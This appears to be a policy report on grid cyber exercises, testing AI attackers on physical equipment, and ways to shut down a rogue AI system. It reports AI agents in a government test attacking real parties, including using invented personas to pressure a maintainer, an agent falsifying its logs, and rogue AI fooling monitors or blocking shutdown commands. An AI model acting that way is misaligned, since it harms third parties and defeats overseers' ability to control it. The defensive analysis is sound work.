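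Six utilities took part in the October 2023 exercise. Together they ran fictional companies using commercial relays and controllers like those in their own substations, and they could bring their own hardware and settings to test. After each round of attacks, the red team explained what it had done, and the defenders described what they had seen (Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024)).

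The 2025 exercise was larger. The Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025) counts more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations and six scenarios. They formed three defending teams, each with people from security, control and engineering, and other participants practised hunting for intruders. Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, lists four kinds of attacker:

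- unskilled intruders who make a lot of noise
- criminals who steal data
- attackers who want to cause as much disruption as possible
- skilled intruders who stay hidden and plan a particular physical effect

This range of attackers is useful because a crew can learn the wrong lesson from practising against only one of them. A crew that has faced only noisy intruders may assume a quiet network is safe. Against the skilled group, it has to notice a breaker or relay behaving slightly oddly while every screen looks normal.

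The clearest failure participants have described was in communication between security staff and operators. Kaber Esplin, who manages IT for a small cooperative in Utah, said that security staff saw an alert but the operators did not know what it meant for the grid. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* reports that the organisers also degraded communications and changed the attack twice a day. Ronald Navarra of the Guam Power Authority told the American Public Power Association that fast, structured communication between the control room and the security team limits the damage.

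A utility can act on this cheaply by having the two teams write down in advance, for each common alert, which equipment it concerns, what the worst effect would be and what the operator should check. Operators could then be told "Somebody may be able to open the hospital's breaker" instead of "Suspicious login on host 14", which means little in a control room.

Most of the public evidence about Liberty Eclipse consists of comments like these from invited participants, and nearly all are favourable. The organisers run it as a no-fault exercise rather than a contest. This probably makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell whether crews in 2025 were faster than those in 2023. The department could publish detection and restoration times without naming the utilities, which would preserve most of the openness. A separate week for cooperatives was due to run from 29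 September to 2 October 2026.

The defenders in these exercises face a human red team, according to the Department of Energy's programme page, *Liberty Eclipse*. This prepares them well for the attackers of the past decade, but they do not learn how they would cope with a much faster one.

### Locked Shields 2026

In April 2026, 16 multinational teams competed in Locked Shields by defending the networks of fictional countries. The teams included more than 4,000 people from 41 countries. The 2025 edition used virtual copies of national systems. For 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training company, connected its power-generation equipment to a transmission system that NATO's centre had built.

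The generation system had 69 physical control devices, including controllers and operator screens, and 99 virtual machines. If one team's generator failed, the shortage affected the neighbouring teams. Delayed data could also make the grid react, so a defender who slowed the network with heavy security checks could cause a problem even without a red team attack. Every night the builders reset all the components to a verified state so the teams could start from the same point each morning.

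Each team had to keep electricity flowing, keep the office and control networks connected, stay able to monitor and control the equipment, and avoid actions that could destabilise the grid. Live dashboards showed the generation level. The SANS Institute (2026) described reliable generation as the mission, not just a scoring metric. It did not say how many points a team lost for each minute without power, or how much generation counted relative to the other tasks.

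The joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first overall, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026*, and the Polish-Czech team came fourth. These rankings do not show which team kept the most power on, because the teams also defended air defence, voting and 5G systems. The organisers do not appear to have released a separate score for the power system.

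Such a score would need to separate a team's own mistakes from the effects of its neighbours' failures. If two teams each lost a fifth of their generation, one because it left a controller exposed and the other because a neighbour's failure destabilised its plant, a score based only on output would rate them equally. The organisers could correct for this by comparing each team's losses with those in a replay where the neighbours' systems keep working.

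Most of the defenders were military staff who do not normally work with industrial controls. Singapore's side of the winning team included people from its energy regulator for the first time, according to MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Singapore had also been on the winning team in 2025 without them, so their participation does not by itself explain the victory.

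The organisers' newest lesson was about AI. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a representative of NATO's centre as saying that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, in a form that did not exist a year earlier. The centre has not published a comparison of teams with and without language models.

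### What real equipment adds, and what a small grid leaves out

Exercises on a test range show how long it takes to carry out an order. To isolate a substation, somebody has to find the right cable or setting, check what else depends on it and confirm that the attacker has lost access. If that takes 25 minutes, the response plan has to allow for that time.

Equipment also has physical limits that a script tends to leave out. A breaker's spring needs time to recharge between operations, and a hot motor may have to cool before it can restart. Sensors that show when a machine is near its limit let experimenters look for damaging commands without destroying the machine.

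Workload is hard to imagine. An operator who can easily handle one false reading may be overwhelmed by 40 alarms, two phone calls and a display that doesn't match what the technician outside reports. False readings are especially hard to rehearse on paper, because the facilitator has to tell the players what they see, and the players then suspect the reading is false. On the range, the crew has to find out whether a physical breaker is open or closed.

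Other organisers are also adding physical equipment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the US National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise fully integrated a physical component for the first time in 2026, after running it separately in an earlier year. In April, Utah's National Guard rehearsed at a working water treatment plant and flew specialists in by helicopter. Observers rated response time and communication (DVIDS, *Utah National Guard and local partners respond to a simulated cyberattack*, 2026). Unlike an exercise on an island range, one at a real plant tests travel, access and local staff, but the Utah organisers had to simulate the damage because the plant was supplying customers.

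Plum Island has about a dozen substations and 250 participants, or around 20 people per substation, whereas a real utility may have one crew for 20 substations. The island's lines run at 13.2 kilovolts. Long transmission lines at much higher voltages behave differently in a black start, because the voltage at the far end of a lightly loaded line can rise dangerously high. A small grid also does not reproduce queues for spare transformers or disputes between regions over whose customers get power back first. The time taken to restore the island's grid is therefore a poor guide to how long a country would need, although the time a crew takes to recognise a false reading at one substation may be fairly similar on a real grid.

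### A bench test for a machine-speed attacker

CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the Red Kraken game, wants Congress to fund exercises at CISA, the intelligence agencies, the military and transport agencies, with AI agents playing the opponent. CSIS suggests varying the warning time, the order of attacks and the cooperation of private companies, and testing parts of a bill against an AI attacker while lawmakers draft it. But Red Kraken only involved moving tokens between targets, so an agency that wants to know whether a crew can save a substation needs to run the exercise on real equipment.

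The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has already built a suitable kind of attacker. Its ALOHA system uses Anthropic's Claude to turn a written description of an attack into working steps and runs them against an offline test system. On a model of a water treatment plant, an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours, whereas preparing one normally takes weeks, according to the laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how the agent chose another known method by itself when one tool failed. The test was run in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long surpassed.

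Those three hours measure how quickly the laboratory could prepare and repeat an attack, not how a defending crew would fare. Software-only tests have the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. By May the model had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. But as The Decoder noted of the April tests, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

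A national agency could fill this gap with a copy of one substation. It might have a small generator and six circuits, each with a breaker and a 50-kilowatt heater to stand in for customers. The relays and controllers should match a real utility's in model, firmware and settings, and that utility's staff would defend them. A water company could do the same with two pumps that move water back and forth between tanks.

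To prevent damage, the organisers should wire fuses, an overspeed trip on the generator and a relay that blocks badly timed connections directly to the machines, where no network command can reach them. Another device can cap how often each breaker operates. These protections could also make the defenders look better than they are. Whenever one of them acts, the organisers should record the machine as lost and keep it out of service for the rest of the run, unless the real substation has the same protection.

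A human red team first carries out the attack by hand to prove that it is possible and to measure how long a person needs for each step. The AI agent then prepares its own version on a spare copy of the system. It attacks at full speed in half of the runs, and in the other half the organisers add pauses to match the human pace. Comparing the agent's full-speed and slowed runs is better than comparing the agent with a person, who would differ in skill as well as speed.

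The number of steps an attacker completes before the crew stops it is roughly

steps completed = (time to detect + time to isolate) ÷ time per step

Suppose the attack has 60 steps and the crew needs 20 minutes to detect it and another 20 to isolate it. At three minutes a step, the attacker has completed 13 steps when the crew cuts it off. At ten seconds a step, it finishes all 60 in ten minutes, before the crew detects it. To stop the faster attacker at step 13, the crew would have to detect and isolate it in just over two minutes. People are unlikely to do that reliably, so the agency would learn that some of the isolation has to be automatic.

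Each measure needs an exact start and finish. The organisers should report the measures together, because a crew could do well on any single one without defending the substation well.

| Measure | Start | Finish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The attacker's first action | The first alarm that identifies an affected device | A crew that raises alarms constantly looks fast |
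| Time to isolate | That alarm | A test message confirms that the attacker can no longer send commands | Disconnecting everything gives the best time |
| Load kept on | The start of the run | The end of the run | The attacker may still have access while the power is on |
| Time to restore | The first loss of power | All six circuits have run for 30 minutes on settings the crew has checked | A crew that skips the checks will look faster unless someone verifies them |

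Load kept on is the energy the circuits received as a share of what they would have used without an attack. Six 50-kilowatt circuits would use 1,200 kilowatt-hours over four hours. If three lose power for an hour and all six lose it for another half hour, they go without 300 kilowatt-hours, and the crew has kept 75 per cent of the load on. The organisers should report the figure for the most important circuit, such as a hospital's, separately.

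Six crews could each face a fast and a slower attack, with half facing the fast one first. The two attacks would need to be different but similarly difficult, because a crew would recognise a repeated attack. If speed made no difference, the chance that all six crews would lose more load in the fast run would be 1 in 64. A few extra runs should contain an ordinary sensor fault and no attacker, to show which crews cut off healthy equipment. With one run a day and a verified reset each night, the whole test would take about three weeks. The agency could then repeat it with software that can disconnect remote access without an operator's approval, to find out whether faster isolation saves more load than false alarms lose.

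### When the AI red team breaks the rules

An AI agent told to attack one system may attack others. CSIS cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of how fast the threat is growing, but its proposals for AI-driven games include no rules for confining the agent that plays the attacker.

A government test went wrong in this way in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

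AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the task instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

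The incident is a strong reason to deny red-team agents internet access, but only a weak reason to avoid using them. At AISI's rate of 10 breaches in 122 runs, 20 runs would have about an 82 per cent chance of at least one breach. The figure for a bench test could be much higher or lower, since AISI's runs influenced each other and the rate depended on the models and the task. An agency should still plan as though the agent will test every boundary, and apply the isolation rules for replicators even if the agent has not been told to copy itself.

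The bench should have no connection to live grid equipment, because test data can reach live systems, as it did at NORAD in 1979. Its tools can come from a local store of software, as in the Toronto worm test. The model is harder to bring inside the range, because the strongest models run on their developers' computers. An open-weight model can run on a server inside the range, but it may be some months behind what a well-equipped attacker would use. To test a stronger model, the agency would need either a copy from the developer or a gateway that passes only requests to the model and its replies. The gateway leaves a path out of the range, so it needs its own monitor and a person who can cut the connection.

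AISI is adding monitoring that watches each run in real time and can block actions outside the permitted scope. On the bench, a run should end the first time the agent tries to connect to an address that is not permitted. The organisers should keep the record of that run and count it in the results. If they left it out and repeated the test until the agent stayed within scope, they would lose their best evidence about whether the agent is safe to use in the next exercise.

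## Emergency shutdown as a response to a spreading AI system

OpenAI can now stop a model on its own servers within 35 seconds of an order, but nobody has a comparable way to stop an AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers around the world. A RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three drastic options and found none of them reliable: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose these options because the United States could conceivably use each one alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

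In May 2026 Gruetzemacher, who had peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, proposed a graded response that begins with much smaller steps, such as isolating a single data centre.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A government might detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude in the hope of wrecking the computers that a spreading AI system runs on. The explosion produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which can destroy the small components connected to it.

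One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse stays above three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Nobody knows how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would disable. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may shield their computers well. Long power lines pick up far more energy than short wires. The pulse could therefore spare many of the AI system's computers while wrecking the grid that people need to fight the system.

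Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. In June 1980 a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines, and real warheads exploding over another country would be much harder to explain. Vermeer points out that if officials know where the AI system is running, they can cut the power to that data centre or region instead. The pulse would make sense only if they did not know, and it would then have to hit almost everything.

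### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looked at three things a government might try to disable.

The first is the routing system, which directs traffic between networks. Disabling it would require control of most of the large backbone companies, many of them outside the United States.

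The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down, because only twelve organisations run its main servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. In Palisade's international test, an AI agent needed about 54 minutes each time to copy itself, so a day would leave time for about 26 successive copies. The directory also exists for human convenience, so losing it might hinder the people chasing the AI system more than the system itself.

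Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. However, the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of it in time would be physically impossible. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system, though the system would probably keep spreading.

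Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise the search without the internet. Payments, traffic control and many industrial control links would also be down. The damage would be smaller if utilities could already run in isolation for three months, as Australia asks of its operators.

### AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue system and remove them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them.

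Both tools would themselves be replicators. Strict limits on a hunter's behaviour might make it lose to an opponent without any, but without them the hunter might become a second rogue system. Vermeer sees one possible advantage for the defenders, who could give the hunter whole data centres while the rogue system had to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. Digital vermin would ideally have a built-in off switch, but the rogue system might find and use it.

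Vermeer suggests sending the AI hunters first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. One weakness of this order is that an internet shutdown could cut the control link between the hunters and their operators. Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue system first and then send the hunters. That seems safer, because a hunter that misbehaved on a divided network would be confined to one part of it.

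Vermeer's paper is a strong argument for prevention and for making agreements with other countries before a crisis. Its conclusions don't rule out smaller shutdowns, because he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt, and gives each class one set of measures for accidents and another for adversaries.

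| Class | How far the response goes | After an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic off switches, speed limits on AI decisions, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Restrictions on networks, data centres and robots | Emergency shutdown of AI by regulators, network divisions prepared in advance | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, help from other countries |
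| 2 | Emergency shutdown of vital infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Suppose several companies' AI agents start bidding against each other for electricity and prices soar. A circuit breaker ends the problem by disconnecting them from the market, and staff can reconnect them soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check what went wrong.

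An adversary needs a different response because it will adapt to whatever the defenders do. Officials take deliberate measures of increasing severity, each approved by a higher level of government. They keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them too early restarts the crisis.

The weak point is telling an accident from an adversary, which took a week in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. The choice of response depends on detection and verification, but the framework leaves both to later work. A reasonable compromise would be to let small automatic breakers trip whatever the cause and reset them only after someone has ruled out an adversary.

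Gruetzemacher also wants a breaker to disconnect by default if somebody compromises it. This suits a data centre that trains AI models. At a waterworks, the breaker should disconnect only the AI; otherwise, an attacker could cause an outage by compromising the breaker.

### Markets, grids and reactors

Gruetzemacher compares AI circuit breakers with three kinds of automatic protection that already exist.

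| System | What sets it off | What it does | How it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock exchanges | The S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close | Stops trading, usually for 15 minutes | Trading reopens after the pause |
| Power grid | Frequency leaves its safe range | Relays disconnect customers or generators | Operators reconnect them in stages |
| Nuclear reactor | A measurement such as power or pressure passes a limit | Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds | Engineers find the cause before restarting |

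These systems rely on quantities that instruments can measure and limits that experts agreed on beforehand. Nobody has such a measurement for loss of control of an AI system. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to catch each one. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. Sensors this unreliable would not be licensed for use in a reactor.

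The comparison also fails because an adversarial AI system might learn where the limit is and deliberately stay just below it, which a falling share index does not do. A spreading AI system can also run on computers that belong to thousands of owners in many countries, whereas an exchange can halt its own market and a reactor is in one building.

Circuit breakers for AI will work best on events a machine can count, such as a connection to a forbidden address or more copies running than the operator allowed. They could catch many accidents and careless agents, but they protect less well against a system that hides what it is doing.

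A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. A town whose pumps depend on AI has the same kind of problem, because it still needs water after somebody switches the AI off.

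### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A shutdown is worth its cost only if

probability × harm × effectiveness > cost

Here, the probability is the chance that the danger is real, the harm is the damage the AI system would do if nobody stopped it, and the effectiveness is the share of that harm the shutdown would prevent. Suppose the harm would be $1,000 billion, and the shutdown would prevent half of it and cost $50 billion. The threshold probability is then 50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.1, so officials should act if they think the danger is more than 10 per cent likely to be real.

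The table shows how the threshold changes with the other numbers. The harm is $1,000 billion in every row.

| Shutdown | Effectiveness | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | $50 billion | 10% |
| The system has already spread widely | 0.1 | $50 billion | 50% |
| The shutdown barely affects the system | 0.05 | $50 billion | 100% |
| Society has prepared for the shutdown | 0.5 | $10 billion | 2% |
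| A few data centres only | 0.2 | $1 billion | 0.5% |

The last row supports the players in RAND's exercise who wanted to stop only the riskiest machines, because officials could justify a small shutdown on much weaker evidence than a full one. Having the smaller option also raises the threshold for a full shutdown. If stopping a few data centres already prevents 20 per cent of the harm, the full shutdown prevents another 30 per cent for an extra $49 billion, so its threshold rises to about 16 per cent.

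The fourth row shows why Gruetzemacher emphasizes preparing for the shutdown itself, with reserves of food, medicine and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown they know people will survive. AI companies could help by keeping older, weaker models ready as replacements, as the blog post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes. Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this is speculation.

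If the system is spreading, waiting for better evidence makes a shutdown less effective. If a six-hour delay cuts its effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold for ordering it doubles to 20 per cent. Leaders tend to wait anyway, because shutdowns are expensive and unpopular. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the problem with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before the storm arrived. More than 70,000 people were unable to leave.

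Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule that allows each class of shutdown once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the shutdown would. The rule is easy to explain but could be too slow. If the damage started at $1 billion and doubled every 12 hours, officials would have to wait almost three days to order a shutdown that would do $50 billion in damage. They cannot undo past damage, so they should base the decision on the harm they can still prevent.

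Nobody can estimate the probability accurately during a crisis, so the formula is more useful beforehand. Planners can use it to see that making shutdowns less damaging and more precise lowers the threshold.

### How often a breaker would trip by mistake

Suppose an automatic breaker checks for danger once a minute and has a one-in-a-million chance of tripping wrongly at each check. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of at least one false trip is

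1 − (1 − 0.000001)^525,600 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. With 100 such breakers around the country, one would trip wrongly about once a week.

One automatic breaker would average about 0.53 false trips a year, and whether that is acceptable depends on what it disconnects. If each false trip halts one AI agent and costs $10,000, the operator loses an average of about $5,300 a year. If each false trip shuts down vital infrastructure and costs $50 billion, the average loss is about $26 billion a year. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for class 2 shutdowns, with a possible exception for extreme cases in which people could no longer act.

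Designers can reduce false trips by requiring two sensors to agree before the breaker trips. If the sensors' errors were independent, a false trip would almost never happen. If 1 per cent of the errors had a common cause, such as a bad software update, the yearly chance of a false trip would be about 0.5 per cent, still far lower than with one sensor. But requiring agreement also makes the breaker more likely to miss a real emergency. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of emergencies, both detect only about 90 per cent. Nuclear plants commonly use three or four sensors and act when any two agree. Under that rule, three sensors that each detect 95 per cent of emergencies would trip the breaker in about 99 per cent of them.

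To be 95 per cent confident that a breaker trips falsely less than once in a million checks, an operator would need about three million checks without a false trip. At one check a minute, a single breaker would take 5.7 years. A hundred breakers could do it in three weeks, if those weeks were typical of the year. The operator can run the breakers in a mode that records each trip without disconnecting anything.

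### Who may order a shutdown

The United States has a plan for the most serious cyberattacks but no law specifically for shutting down a rogue AI system. In November 2026 Newsweek described how the government would respond to a "black"-level attack, the highest of six levels, which poses an imminent threat to vital infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The plan dates from 2016, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek newspaper report on the story.

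According to the Newsweek passages in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan*, under the draft a joint group would coordinate the federal response, the FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter the threat, and CISA would give technical help. These roles would help agencies work together, but they would not authorize anyone to switch off a private company's computers, because a plan cannot create new legal powers.

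*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Cutting power might not work either, since on-site backup supplies kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent cases.

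Colgan and colleagues give an example of how a gap in responsibility can arise between companies. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented servers. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The firm notices nothing because the agent falsifies its logs, and the model's developer has no control over either the agent or the servers.

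The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would fill part of the gap by requiring large AI companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or stop their models. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible grounds include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

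Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so the government would have no switch of its own. A company that disobeyed could be liable for up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but asking would not suspend the order. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt vital infrastructure.

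The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous year, which would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in the example. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

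Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His concern about speed is justified, especially when a company has lost control of its own model. But without the law, companies need not have an off switch at all, so a minimum would still be an improvement for those that have none.

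In May 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct power. His amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The equipment and exercises address the practical side of a shutdown, which Colgan and colleagues think most proposals neglect.

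The government did not endorse that amendment. It also resisted a similar one from Lord Clement-Jones, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed its own clause, which would let it inspect AI companies, including those based abroad, and test their systems.

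A shutdown order can also affect people in other countries. If the US government ordered an American company to stop a model, a British water utility that used it would lose access. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. The dependence is real, though Boost would gain if customers moved to British suppliers.

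### Protecting the shutdown command

A national off switch would be an attractive target. Someone who could forge the command could cause a blackout without breaking into any power station, and an AI system that could block the command would be harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might compromise the computers that deliver the command, deceive the people responsible for it, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody thinks a shutdown is necessary.

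Hand-pulled switches remove part of the danger, because nobody can operate them over a network. Gruetzemacher recommends them for all large power plants and grids, with two people physically present to authorise a restart. At a data centre, the switch has to disconnect the backup generators and batteries as well as the grid. But somebody has to reach every site, so these switches suit a few large data centres better than thousands of small ones.

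Requiring two people to approve an order protects against one person who has been deceived or bribed. Suppose five officials hold keys, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving each of them. The attacker would succeed about 4.9 per cent of the time if any one official could order a shutdown, but only about 0.1 per cent of the time if two had to agree. The rule need not cause much delay. If each official can be reached at night 90 per cent of the time, at least two of the five would be available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if there were only two key holders and both were needed.

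These figures hold only if the officials judge independently. If all five rely on the same screen, falsifying it may fool them all, so at least one needs a separate source of information, as NORAD's officers had.

Another approach is to make equipment stop unless it keeps receiving permission. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Blocking messages to such a chip would not keep a rogue system running, because the chip would stop when its licence ran out. But if a hospital's computers needed licences, an attacker could stop them by blocking the renewals. These licences make most sense for data centres that train or run the most powerful models, and much less for equipment that people need in an emergency.

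If a utility's night operator already has authority to disconnect an AI agent, the shutdown doesn't depend on a national order that an attacker could forge or block. But hundreds of sites might react to the same false alarm at once, which is another reason to disconnect only the agent and not the generators or pumps.
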